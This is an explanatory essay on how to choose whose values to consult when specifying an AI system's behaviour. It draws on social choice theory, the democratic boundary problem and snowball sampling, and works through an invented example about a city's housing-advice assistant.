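# Choosing Whose Values to Consult When People Help Specify How an AI Should Behave

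## What is being decided when participants are chosen

Companies that build AI systems usually decide how those systems should behave. To shape the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, they rely heavily on two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles in ordinary language, and a model uses the list to criticise and grade answers during training. Both methods depend on human judgment, but neither determines whose judgment to use. Collective specification means drawing an AI system's rules or values from many people instead of from its developer alone. Some AI developers and public bodies have run exercises that do this.

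The case for asking many people starts from disagreement about values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that even someone who found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who did not accept it. He proposed looking instead for a fair way to select principles. Appealing to "the values of humanity" does not solve the problem because, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), no such unified set exists at any useful level of detail. The technical paper *Beyond Preferences* (2026) likewise leaves aside the question of which principles are best. It presents a method for deriving a short constitution from what stakeholders say they value and the reasons they give.

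Here, a stakeholder is a person or group that affects an AI system or is affected by it, whether or not they use it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use the word just as broadly, so it can include the general public. They also point out that stakeholders could have a say at many stages of development, including the decision to build a system, the choice of training data and labels, and the choice of the training objective. The same people need not be given the same weight at each stage.

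### Three steps

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the task into three decisions: who participates (standing), how to find out what they value (measurement), and how to combine their answers into something an AI system can follow (aggregation). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also treats these decisions separately, and each can change the result.

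Baum illustrated the question of standing with self-driving cars. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and reduces pollution for everyone else. A car that learns its habits from its occupants gives standing to them but not to the people outside.

The second decision matters because people are not consistent. Baum imagined an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. A car that learned from her driving would go quickly, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and either result could arguably reflect her real view. Baum also cited a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The measured rates ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the researchers had used different procedures.

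For the third decision, Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, here labelled X, Y and Z.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, X over Y, and Y wins.

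Baum thought the organisers could not hand all three decisions to the participants. A group can debate who belongs in it, but somebody has to convene it first, and the choice of whom to convene shapes the debate. His example is women's suffrage, which women in the United States and elsewhere first obtained when men voted for it. Bachmann and colleagues would like a deliberative council, advised by experts, to decide how much weight each group of stakeholders receives. That would take the decision away from engineers, which may well be an improvement, but someone would still have to pick the council.

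### Why the first step limits the other two

The table of 23 voters also shows that changing the participants can change the winner even when the rule stays the same. Suppose the organisers fail to reach two of the four people who rank Z first, X second and Y third. Instant runoff still eliminates Z, but Y now beats X by 11 to 10, even though nobody's ranking has changed.

A more general version of the point follows from the mathematics in Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They describe what person *n* values as a list of numbers, θₙ, with one number for each relevant feature of the system's behaviour. On the assumption that a person's values are a weighted sum of those features, a second list, ψ, can capture the system's overall effect. The person's welfare is then θₙ · ψ: multiply the matching entries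 and add up the results. The best system for a group of N people is the one that maximises

w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + w₂(θ₂ · ψ) + … + w_N(θ_N · ψ),

where each w is the weight that the organisers give to one person. If the N people are only those whom the organisers asked, anyone else has no term in the sum. Suppose a rule is worth +1 to each of two people and −3 to a third. With equal weights, the total across all three is −1 and the rule fails. If the organisers ask only the first two, the total is +2 and the rule passes. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to add protections, such as a limit on the harm that any individual suffers, but a limit of that kind cannot help the third person here, because the calculation contains no record of the harm.

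An experiment with real ratings shows how hard such a gap can be to notice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. They then simulated letting a small group choose a model. They repeatedly drew 100 people at random from their representative US sample, picked the model with the highest average rating among those 100, and checked how well it suited various parts of the population. They then repeated the procedure with groups of 100 white participants. The all-white groups tended to choose models with a slightly higher average rating across the whole US sample than the mixed groups did, but non-white participants were worse off. An organiser who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the narrower group was the better one to ask.

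Some of the dissatisfaction in that study would have arisen whichever participants were chosen. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among the handful on offer, so any single model would have disappointed many people.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether differences between raters show up in models trained on their ratings. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives', and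 the gap between copies trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar. These effects are modest, and another language model did the scoring, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal.

In the same study, the method of combining answers mattered more than the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points, while training on the majority verdict cut it by 16. Choosing participants therefore does not always have the largest effect, but it limits the later steps, which can only use the answers the organisers have collected.

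Organisers can partly make up for not being able to ask some people by letting others speak for them or by predicting their views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives for small children and animals, and Bachmann and colleagues mention advocacy organisations and regulators as intermediaries for the wider public. For prediction, Conitzer and colleagues sketch a model that learns to predict ratings from a person's characteristics and then simulates the ratings of a crowd that resembles the full stakeholder population. They expect this to work only if the simulated people come from the same distribution as the people who supplied the training data, a condition that clearly fails for a group the organisers never reached. With either approach, organisers still have to choose people, as representatives or as sources of data.

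### Populations, samples and networks

Survey statisticians distinguish between the target population and the sampling frame. Here, the target population is everyone whose values the exercise should reflect, and the sampling frame is the list or mechanism organisers can use to select members of that population. Sometimes no complete list exists. *Conducting Surveys*, from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, gives the example of income tax evaders. An auditor who wants to study them may have to settle for a list of people the tax authority is already pursuing, and then judge whether that group is good enough for the purpose.

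A person's inclusion probability is their chance of being in the sample. Suppose a city wants to hear from its 40,000 adults and draws 200 names at random from the public library's list of 10,000 adult card-holders. Each card-holder has an inclusion probability of 200 in 10,000, or 1 in 50. The other 30,000 adults have an inclusion probability of zero, which would not change if the city drew 2,000 names. When part of the target population has no chance of selection, statisticians call the resulting error coverage error.

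In probability sampling, organisers select people at random and can calculate each person's chance of being included. These chances need not be equal. If younger people are twice as likely to be selected, an analyst can count each of their answers half as much. Statistics Canada's *Sampling and Weighting Technical Report, Census of Population, 2016* recommends probability sampling for drawing conclusions about a whole population, because it lets statisticians estimate how far the sample's results are likely to be from the true values. A random sample can still be unrepresentative, especially if it is small, so the statement in Oxford University Press' study guide *Social Research Methods* (2019) that random selection "ensures" a representative sample is too strong. When Kirk and colleagues reduced their random samples from 100 people to 50, 20 and 10, the risk of choosing a model that served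 the population badly increased.

In non-probability sampling, nobody knows each person's chance of being selected. Examples include calling for volunteers, inviting familiar experts and asking participants to bring in others. Sometimes it is the only option. Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *7b. Sampling Part 2*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of interviewing Indigenous survivors of Canada's residential schools. The attendance records are not always public, and many no longer exist, so a researcher has no full list to sample from. An organiser can learn a great deal from a non-probability sample about what objections people have to a draft rule, but it is much weaker evidence of what share of tenants support the rule.

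Where there is no good list, organisers often rely on who knows whom. A network consists of people and the links between them. A link can run both ways, as when two people are friends or work together, or it can have a direction, as when one person recommends another who may not return the recommendation. The links also depend on the question people are asked. "Whom should we consult?" and "Whom do you trust?" could easily produce different networks among the same people.

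### An invented example: the housing assistant

In this invented example, a city needs rules for an AI assistant that will advise residents on rent disputes and housing benefit. Among other things, the rules must cover what the assistant tells a tenant who wants to withhold rent over a broken boiler, and how much help it gives a landlord who wants to evict someone. City officials want to consult people before they write the rules. The target population is only seven people, which keeps the example small enough to check by hand.

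The last column of the table lists whom else each person said the city should consult. Each name in that column represents a link from the person in that row to the person named, so the first row contains links from A to B, C and D.

| Person | Role | Recommends |
|---|---|---|
| A | City housing officer | B, C, D |
| B | Tenants' union organiser | D, E |
| C | Landlords' association secretary | A, F |
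| D | Legal-aid lawyer | A, B |
| E | Tenant in the union | B |
| F | Small landlord | C |
| G | Lodger without a contract | None recorded |

Nobody names G.

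## Deciding who has a claim to be asked

Nobody recommended G, but the city might still have an obligation to ask G. Political philosophers have studied a similar question, which they call the boundary problem: who should have a right to take part in which decisions? Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives an example from Stockholm, where residents voted in a referendum on congestion charges but regular commuters from the suburbs could not. The commuters object to the choice of voters, so counting the votes correctly would not answer their complaint. A consultation gives people less say than a vote does, but organisers can draw on the same arguments when they decide whom to include.

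### People whom the decision affects

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle. In Arrhenius's version, people who are relevantly affected by a decision should have influence over it, and more influence the more it affects them. He discusses Barsebäck, a nuclear power plant that Sweden built on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen and within 40 kilometres of the whole city. Swedish voters controlled the location through their parliament, while the Danes, who would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, had almost no say.

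For Arrhenius, a decision relevantly affects someone if some of its possible outcomes would leave that person better or worse off than other outcomes would, according to a suitable measure. He does not want the measure to include every kind of distress. Someone may be miserable about what a neighbour reads or does in bed and still have no claim to control it. Similarly, a resident who merely dislikes having lodgers next door would gain no claim to shape the housing assistant's advice to them.

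The principle can also be circular, because who is affected can depend on what the group decides to discuss. Suppose the officials consider only questions about boilers. A lodger facing eviction then has little at stake. If they consider letting the assistant draft eviction notices, the same lodger has a lot at stake, but the subject may not come up unless lodgers are in the room. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concludes that a consistent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to including the whole world. Hultin Rosenberg, in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (2020), finds that version implausible and proposes including only those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. In the city's case,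 this would include lodgers, since officials can foresee questions about eviction. It would exclude people who would gain or lose only from a change in national rent law, which the city cannot make.

Organisers often avoid these questions by consulting whoever lives in the area. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin explains why that once made sense. People who live near one another tend to have more frequent, varied, deep and certain dealings with each other than with people far away, which gives them good reason to make decisions together. Nearness mattered only as a sign of such dealings, and it has become a less reliable sign. A landlord who lives abroad and lets six flats in the city has more to do with the city's tenants than a resident who owns her home and never rents out a room.

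### People who are subject to the rule

Under the all-subjected principle, the people whom a law binds should have a say in making it. Arrhenius doubts that this keeps the group smaller. He argues that Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he travelled without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, since the authorities there could prosecute anyone who came to the country and broke it. Some laws apply even to people who stay abroad. Goodin points out in Fung and Gray that states claim the right to prosecute people who counterfeit their currency or plan acts of terrorism, wherever those people are. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the best account of what it means to be subject to a law. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle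 as a subset of the all-affected one.

The principle is hard to apply to rules for an AI system, because those rules bind the system and the organisation that runs it. A strict reading would include no tenants or landlords, since the housing assistant's rules do not bind them. A looser reading would include people whose requests the assistant grants or refuses. It would include G only if G used the assistant, or if a city office relied on the assistant's advice when handling G's case. A reading modelled on the seat-belt argument would include everyone who could ever use the assistant, including G, so it would not help the officials choose whom to ask.

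### A say in proportion to the stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference that the choice makes to their interests, which include more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake. On their view, people with no stake should have no formal power, and equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, as they think is true of general elections.

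One of their arguments appeals to equal respect. If a decision touches a few people deeply and the rest hardly at all, one vote each puts the few under the control of people who are barely concerned. Another argument uses a theorem. Take two options, x and y, and let I(x) be a number for how well x serves a person's interests. Let f be a function that rises with I but flattens out, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Give each person a voting weight of

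|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes according to their interests, the option with the higher total of f(I) across the group always wins. The weights of those who vote for x add up to what they gain from having x instead of y, and the weights of those who vote for y add up to what they lose by it, so x wins exactly when the gains are larger than the losses. Since every option has one total, majorities cannot form a cycle as they did among the 23 voters in the earlier table.

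Let f be the square root, and suppose the city must choose between two rules. The assistant could draft an eviction notice whenever a landlord asks, or first send the landlord to an adviser. A landlord has 144 points under the first rule and 100 under the second, while a lodger has 4 and 36. The landlord has more at stake in raw points, 44 against 32. After taking square roots, the landlord's weight is 12 − 10 = 2 and the lodger's is 6 − 2 = 4, so the lodger's vote counts twice as much as the landlord's.

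One objection is that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best decision and would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that it is possible to know how much a choice matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. Officials may know that eviction rules matter greatly to lodgers, for example, but not what lodgers want the assistant to do. The reply is fair when stakes are only roughly known, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base the measure of stakes on a conception of social justice, and people disagree about that too.

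They treat proportionality as a guideline because exact weights do not always produce proportional influence. A person with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never change the result, since any two of the others form a majority. They also reject extra votes for expertise. A housing officer or a lawyer may sway a discussion by giving good reasons, but knowing more about housing law does not give either a right to represent other people's interests.

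In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Tanasoca, which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. A lodger could use all of it on eviction and none on housing benefit. The officials then don't have to measure anyone's stakes. But someone with a lot at stake in every decision gets no more power than someone with little at stake in any of them.

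### Why the group cannot simply vote on its own membership

Before the seven people in the housing example could vote on who should belong to the group, somebody would have to decide who could vote. Putting that decision to a vote would raise the same question again, without end. Frederick Whelan, in a 1983 article that Arrhenius quotes, concluded that democracy cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". In Northern Ireland, for example, a unionist might accept a referendum of Northern Ireland alone or of the whole United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist might regard both boundaries as arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and another referendum would only renew their dispute about who should vote.

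Arrhenius replies by separating democracy as a method from democracy as an ideal. Voting is a method that people choose because it serves a further goal, so nobody should expect it to justify who gets to vote. If the goal is a fair distribution of power, a principle such as the all-affected one can determine who should take part. People can defend that principle by argument without first voting on it.

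In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller thinks neither the affected nor the subjected principle is satisfactory. He would settle three questions together: whom the decisions apply to, who belongs to the deciding body, and which issues it may decide. This approach suits the housing assistant because adding eviction to the agenda changes who ought to be heard.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, goes further and rejects the search for a single general principle. She borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may be deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but has no right to a say in it. Candidates for a university job likewise have no right to a say in who is hired. The university could reasonably leave the choice to the whole department, a committee, or a committee with outside experts, depending on what works best there. She thinks people's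 being affected by a decision matters more to how it is made than to who makes it, because decision-makers should often take those people's interests into account.

This criticism is weaker against consultation than against voting. When officials ask G about evictions, they learn about an interest they ought to consider, but they still make the decision themselves. Even so, being affected does not always give someone a claim to be asked. Valentini notes that a hiring panel owes candidates fair and professional treatment but should not choose among them according to their interests. Similarly, a landlord who wants help keeping deposits illegally would lose out if the assistant refused, but the city has no reason to count that loss.

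The officials therefore have to start with a list that no vote has authorised. They can give a reason for each inclusion and exclusion, publish the list as provisional, and let people who have been left out challenge it. They still decide who is on the first list, but these steps make their choices easier to contest.

### Those who cannot answer

Young children, future people and animals have interests but cannot fill in a questionnaire. If having interests at stake is enough, all three have a claim under the all-affected principle, and Arrhenius mentions proxies as a way to represent them. *Defining the demos* (2012) challenges this use of the principle, arguing that democratic procedures are about the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, and some beings with interests are not agents. It focuses on what anyone may permissibly do rather than on who decides. On this approach,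 the city might protect small children by forbidding the assistant to help a landlord cut off a family's heating, whatever the participants say.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö gives a different reason for leaving out distant generations. He argues that people today cannot affect those living several generations from now, so excluding them does not breach the all-affected principle. One familiar argument for this kind of view is that today's choices also change who will be born. A person born because of a decision cannot complain that a different decision would have given them a better life, since they would not have existed. This is hard to accept as a complete account of harm, because burying poison near a well seems to wrong whoever drinks from it in 200 years, regardless of how that person came to exist.

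The all-subjected principle gives mixed results for children, future people and animals. Children are subject to laws that govern their schooling and care. Future people will be subject to any law that lasts long enough, but they are not subject to it yet. Animals have no legal duties, so they qualify only if coercion, such as officials seizing a neglected dog, counts as subjection.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who offer the most detailed treatment, think everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and that people should represent themselves whenever they can. If someone isn't competent enough to do so fully, a trustee should hold the rest of that person's share. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of that person's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept an age limit for children because most children become competent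 at similar ages, so the limit implies no stigma. They would treat all adults above a minimum level of competence equally, since a public ranking would humiliate those at the bottom. They also think prisoners should usually keep the vote, because political decisions will affect them after their release.

For the main political issues, they would spread children's representation equally over the whole electorate instead of giving parents extra votes. If every adult starts with one vote and receives the same additional fraction, no result changes, so children benefit only if adults also change how they vote. A separate trustee, like the dedicated representatives that Conitzer and colleagues suggest for small children and animals, could at least put an objection on record, though choosing a good spokesperson is difficult.

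AI researchers face the same problem when they choose whose preferences a system should learn from. Conitzer and colleagues list how earlier projects recruited people, including through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, where people do paid tasks online. In practice, being available for such work mattered more in those projects than having a stake in the system.

Baum's question of standing also applies to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, even though it does not call for sampling people's views. He imagined a very powerful AI acting on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An infant could perhaps count through the adult she would become. But the designers would still have to specify whose minds the AI should start from, a group often called the extrapolation base. If the base contains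 only living humans, a cow counts only as much as those humans would come to care about cows. If it also contains cows, somebody has to explain what a better-informed cow would want. The AI cannot settle whom to include by asking the base, because the dispute is about who belongs in it.

### From principles to a list of people

Value sensitive design is a method for taking moral values into account throughout the design of a technology. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes its three kinds of work: identifying the stakeholders and values involved, studying what those stakeholders need and think, and building and testing technical solutions. Designers move back and forth between them, so interviews or an early prototype can lead them to revise their initial list of stakeholders and values. The method covers both direct stakeholders, who use the system,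 and indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected when others do.

The city can begin by listing the decisions that the assistant will influence, and then write down the roles that each decision touches.

| Decision | Direct stakeholder | Indirect stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to withhold rent over a broken boiler | Tenant who asks | Landlord; lodger renting a room from the tenant |
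| Whether to start an eviction | Landlord who asks | Tenant; lodger; lawyer who takes referrals |
| Whether to claim housing benefit | Resident who asks | Others in the household; housing officer |

A lodger appears in the first two rows even if no lodger ever opens the assistant. A list of expected users would have left G out. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also recommend value scenarios, which are imagined stories about the technology and the people around it. In one, a landlord might ask how to remove "a guest" and receive advice that doesn't account for the guest paying rent. To estimate the size of a stake, officials could use Goodin's four features and ask how often, how widely, how deeply and how certainly the assistant's advice will affect someone in each role.

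The next table applies this to the eviction rule. F and G are the landlord and lodger from the square-root example, and all the weights are invented. A and D are better off if the assistant drafts notices, because referrals would add to their workload.

| Person | Better off if the assistant | Equal vote | Weight by stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing officer | Drafts the notice | 1 | 1 |
| B, tenants' union organiser | Refers to an adviser | 1 | 1 |
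| C, landlords' association secretary | Drafts the notice | 1 | 1 |
| D, legal-aid lawyer | Drafts the notice | 1 | 1 |
| E, tenant in the union | Refers to an adviser | 1 | 2 |
| F, small landlord | Drafts the notice | 1 | 2 |
| G, lodger without a contract | Refers to an adviser | 1 | 4 |

G clearly qualifies under the all-affected principle, because losing a room is a serious harm. Under the all-subjected principle, G qualifies only on a looser reading. Under the proportional principle, G holds 4 of the 12 units of weight, or one third, compared with one seventh under equal voting. These figures describe only G's claim. The priority officials actually give it may also depend on whether they regard the claim as legitimate.

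With equal votes, drafting wins by 4 to 3. With weights by stake, referral wins by 7 to 5. If the officials leave G out, drafting wins under both systems, by 4 to 2 with equal votes and by 5 to 3 with weights. The weighted result also depends on their estimate of G's stake. Referral would still win if G had a weight of 3, but a weight of 2 would produce a tie, and with a weight of 1 drafting would win.

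The calculation assumes that people vote in their own interests, but D may not. A legal-aid lawyer might well accept a heavier workload to protect lodgers. If D switched sides, referral would win by 4 to 3 even with equal votes. D might also persuade others, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider legitimate when the influence works through reasons. But D can describe only the lodgers D has met, and G may have concerns that never reach a lawyer. The officials now know they need to hear from a lodger without a contract, but they still have to find one.

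## Finding participants by referral

The officials know they should hear from a lodger without a contract, but they do not know one. The simplest way to find one is to ask the people already on their list. The University of Twente's *Snowball Sampling with Stakeholders*, a page of practical guidance, recommends drawing up a preliminary list and asking the people on it who is missing. In what researchers call snowball sampling, the organisers put the same question to everyone they find this way, so the list keeps growing.

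The statistician Leo Goodman defined the method precisely in his 1961 article *Snowball Sampling*. The researcher first draws a random sample from a population. Each person in the sample names a fixed number, k, of other people in answer to a question such as who their best friends are or whose opinions they seek most often. Those named who were not in the starting sample form the first stage. They answer the same question, and any new people they name form the second stage. The researcher repeats this for s stages, a number fixed in advance. The people in the starting sample are now usually called seeds, and the stages are called waves.

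Goodman wanted to learn about relationships, such as how many pairs of people would name each other. Suppose everyone in a town has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the starting sample, and each person names one best friend. If M pairs name each other, those pairs contain 2M people, and about 2M/10 of them should be in the sample. If a researcher finds 12 people in the sample whose best friends name them back, she can estimate that the town has 60 such pairs.

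That calculation depends on the random start, but organisers of consultations nearly always pick the seeds themselves, which makes the result a non-probability sample. They would have to collect extra information and weight the answers to estimate how many residents support a draft rule.

### Choosing seeds and wording the question

Organisers tend to start with people they know. For *Stakeholder-driven research in the European Climate and Energy Modelling Forum* (2024), workshop organisers held brainstorming sessions where project partners suggested names, then asked the invitees to refer others. The paper warns that such sessions can make the group less representative. It suggests setting selection criteria in advance, or combining the partners' suggestions with online questionnaires open to anyone interested. The organisers also used questionnaires and publicised the workshops on LinkedIn.

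Another safeguard is to divide the starting list by type of stakeholder. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), which presents a method for supporting strategic decisions, began with such a list, then checked and extended it during interviews with 16 stakeholders. In the housing example, the officials could take one seed from the tenants' side and one from the landlords' side. If they choose E and C, the first wave adds A, B and F, so the officials have two people from each side after one round of questions.

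The wording of the referral question also affects whom people name. "Whom should we consult?" may well draw the names of people who are used to being consulted. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses a broader question, but puts it to a language model that plays each stakeholder in turn. The model must list others who are "significantly impacted by or have influence over this system". It gives roles rather than individuals, and the researchers add the new roles to the list and repeat the process.

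Asking for roles also helps with human participants. D, the legal-aid lawyer, may be unable or unwilling to name a particular lodger but could easily tell the officials to talk to lodgers. The officials would then know about a gap in their list, though they would still have to find someone to fill it. A language model could also suggest lodgers, but it would have no information about whether a particular lodger lives in the city or how to contact them.

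Officials can also ask for the name of someone likely to disagree with the person answering. B, the tenants' union organiser, does not recommend anyone from the landlords' side but probably knows who runs the landlords' association. If B named C in answer to this question, a chain that began with E would reach C in the second wave instead of the fourth.

### Limiting names and following the waves

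Organisers usually limit how many names each person can give, so that one participant with a long contact list does not fill the sample. Goodman's k is stricter, because everyone has to give exactly k names. E and F each recommend only one person, so a rule requiring three would force them to add people they had not thought worth mentioning.

A very low limit can end the search too early. Suppose the officials start with A and accept only the first name in each person's row of the earlier table. A names B, B names D, and D names A, who is already on the list. The search stops with a housing officer, a union organiser and a lawyer. With a limit of two names, it would reach all six people who have recommendations on record.

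After each wave, the officials contact the new people and ask them the same question. The table shows whom they find when they accept every name, starting with either A or E.

| | Starting with A | Starting with E |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | B, C, D | B |
| Wave 2 | E, F | D |
| Wave 3 | No new name | A |
| Wave 4 | | C |
| Wave 5 | | F |
| Wave 6 | | No new name |

If the officials start with A, two waves reach everyone who can be found. If they start with E and stop after two waves, they have only E, B and D, none of whom comes from the landlords' side. A reader of the consultation could easily mistake agreement among those three for agreement across the city.

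The officials also have to remove duplicates. Starting with A, they collect 11 recommendations but find only five new people, because several recommendations name someone already on the list. Duplicates are harder to identify in a real exercise than in this lettered example, because one participant may give B's full name while another mentions "the woman who runs the tenants' union", and two different people may share a name. The officials should delete repeated entries from the contact list but keep a separate record of who recommended whom, since they will need it if they want to rank people by their position in the network.

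Two people may also represent the same interest. In the second round of interviews for *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, two of the 12 participants shared responsibility for the same decisions and gave their preferences together, so the researchers counted 11 stakeholders. The city would need a similar rule if both the chair and the secretary of the landlords' association replied.

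People who do not answer cause a different problem, because the officials lose their recommendations too. Only C recommends F, so the officials never learn about F if C ignores their email. Starting with E is even riskier, because every later referral depends on B answering.

### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of waves, as in Goodman's definition. Organisers can also stop when they reach a target number of participants, or when a wave brings no new names. It is best to choose the rule before the first interview, because organisers may otherwise be tempted to stop once enough people have agreed with them.

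Some researchers stop when they find no new kinds of answer, rather than no new names, and call this point saturation. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *RelAItionship Building* to collect examples of AI projects that had involved the public. They stopped when further projects revealed no new categories of recruitment. The stopping point depends on how finely the researchers divide the categories. If the city's officials had one category for everyone who pays to live in someone else's property, E would fill it, and they would see no need to look for a lodger.

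In the housing example, referrals stop producing new names whether the officials start with A or with E, and G is missing both times. The lack of new names shows only that the people they asked have no one else to suggest, given the question and the limit on names. The officials may still have missed someone with a stake. More waves of referrals would not reach G, because none of the other six people recommends G.

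### Why well-connected people turn up more often

Someone known by twenty people can be referred into a snowball sample by any of them, so they have more chances to be included than someone known by only one person. The sociologist Scott Feld described a general version of this in his 1991 article *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do*. He showed that, on average, people's friends have more friends than they do, which is now known as the friendship paradox.

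The explanation is a matter of counting. A person's degree, d, is the number of links they have in a network. If every link is a friendship, someone with d friends appears on d other people's lists of friends. Taking the average over all those lists therefore counts a popular person many times, and someone with no friends does not appear at all. The average degree of the people on the lists is

Σd² / Σd = μ + σ²/μ,

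where Σ means adding up over everyone in the network, μ is the average degree and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much the degrees differ. If everyone has the same number of friends, the variance is zero and the paradox disappears. The more unequal the numbers are, the bigger the gap becomes.

To apply the formula to the housing network, we count any recommendation between two people as one link, whichever way it runs. A and B then have three links each, C and D have two, E and F have one, and G has none. These add up to 12, an average of about 1.7 per person. The squares add up to 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 28, so the person at the other end of a link has 28/12, or about 2.3, links on average. Because this is an average, some people can still have more links than their contacts. A has more than C and D, for example.

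One person can recommend another without being recommended in return, so a person's chance of being recruited depends on how many people would name them, which can differ from how many people they know. Suppose the officials picked one of the seven people at random as the only seed, and everyone they contacted replied. The next table gives each person's chance of being included.

| Person | After one wave | After two waves | When names run out |
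|---|---|---|---|
| A, housing officer | 3/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 |
| B, tenants' union organiser | 4/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 |
| C, landlords' association secretary | 3/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| D, legal-aid lawyer | 3/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 |
| E, tenant in the union | 2/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| F, small landlord | 2/7 | 3/7 | 6/7 |
| G, lodger without a contract | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

B's chance after one wave is 4/7 because B can get in four ways, as the seed or by referral from A, D or E. E and F, the ordinary tenant and the small landlord, each have half that chance. So an exercise that stops early will favour organisers, officials and lawyers over the people they deal with, even if the seed is chosen at random.

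The advantage shrinks in later waves. Once referrals produce no new names, everyone from A to F has the same chance, because a chain that starts with any of them eventually reaches the other five. Following more waves helps E and F a great deal, but G's chance stays at 1/7, the chance of being picked as the seed. Even that is too high, since the officials could draw G at random only if they already had G on a list.

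### A test on a university's access cards

Referral has worked well in at least one large organisation. In 2010 the computer scientists Soo Ling Lim, Daniele Quercia and Anthony Finkelstein published StakeNet, a method for finding the stakeholders of a software project. Each known stakeholder recommends other people and roles, and StakeNet uses the recommendations to rank everyone. The researchers tested it on a project to replace the access cards at University College London, a system with 30,000 users.

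R-bloggers' *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics*, a reanalysis of Lim's data, reports that the search began with 22 names and 28 roles. After four rounds of referral, 61 responses had raised the totals to 127 names, almost six times as many, and 70 roles, two and a half times as many.

Lim also tried a closed questionnaire, which listed 50 possible stakeholders drawn from the project's documents and mixed with the names of other university staff. People were asked to mark the actual stakeholders and could add others. This produced 76 names and 39 roles, far fewer than the open referrals did. The comparison is rough because the two exercises also differed in ways other than the form of the question, but it suggests that a ready-made list can narrow the range of stakeholders people identify.

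To check whether the referrals had found the right people, Lim compared them with a list of 85 stakeholders that she reconstructed from interviews and project documents. The documents ran from the start of the project until after the new system was in use. Recall is the share of such a list that a method finds, so a method that found 51 of the 85 people would have a recall of 60%. Lim and her colleagues reported that StakeNet had high recall for both people and roles.

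They also found that the referrals had uncovered a critical role the project had overlooked, and that overlooking it had significantly affected the project's success. This is probably the best argument for asking people who else to consult. Somebody in the university knew about the missing role, but the project team had never asked the right person.

Referrals can have high recall and still produce many extra names. If the 127 names belong to different people, at least 42 of them were not among the 85. Some of those may have been poor suggestions, while others may have been people whom the project should have involved but didn't, and recall does not measure either problem. R-bloggers also found that some roles on the reconstructed list did not belong to anyone in the referral data.

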